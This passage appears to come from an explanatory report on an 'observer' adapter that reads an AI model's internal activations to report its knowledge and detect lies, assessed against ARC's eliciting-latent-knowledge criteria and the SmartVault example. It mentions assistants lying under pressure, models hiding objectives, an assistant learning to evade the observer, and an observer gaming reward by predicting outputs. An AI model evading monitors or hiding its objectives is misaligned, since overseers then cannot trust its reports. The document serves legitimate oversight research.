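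Someone who needs identical outputs could leave the adapter off while the original assistant replies and turn it on when the observer reads the transcript, although the researchers do not propose this. The main tests already used this arrangement, because the original wrote the transcripts and the adapted network read them. The observer's 0.907 therefore doesn't depend on changing the assistant. As when Dietz and colleagues switch their adapter on for the whole text, this requires a second pass over the conversation and produces activations slightly different from the original assistant's.

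### The design against the 2021 clauses

| Clause | Observer |
|---|---|
| Same inputs and outputs, plus answers in natural language | Met; people can also ask before the assistant replies |
| Similar computation for training | Met easily, with a small adapter and about 550 training steps |
| Similar running time | Met for immediate answers; reasoning adds about 1,700 tokens each time |
| Similar loss when nobody asks a question | Probably met, judging by the standard tests |
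| No answer that the model unambiguously "knows" is worse | Not established |

The solvent test already gives reason to doubt the last clause. An assistant that gives the same answer in at least 12 of 15 neutral trials very probably has that answer available when it gives a different one under pressure. Yet the observer ranked a random lie above a random honest answer only 81% of the time, and Christiano and colleagues would reject a method for one unambiguous failure.

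Because the observer and the assistant share weights, training that gives the assistant bad habits may also change the observer, just as training the observer changed the assistant. The researchers did not test models trained to hide an objective, which Dietz and colleagues used as their main test. They also advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. All their tests used fixed answer choices, so the accuracy of the observer's free-form explanations is unknown.

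The training method has one clear advantage over human labelling. Running the assistant again can show whether a prediction about its behaviour was right, even if nobody understands why. But developers could get the same answer from that run without the observer. For ARC's purpose, the observer is useful only if its accuracy carries over to questions that more runs cannot settle. In the SmartVault, developers could check an answer to "Would the forecast still show a diamond if the plan left out the photograph?" by running the predictor on the shorter plan, but they could not find out whether the diamond is still in the room by running more forecasts.

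An observer could earn full reward on the first question by predicting the predictor's outputs, without learning to translate what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The five tests do not distinguish between these possibilities, because every right answer came from repeated samples or from judges working from the record. None of the tests covers a fact that the assistant knows and people cannot check.
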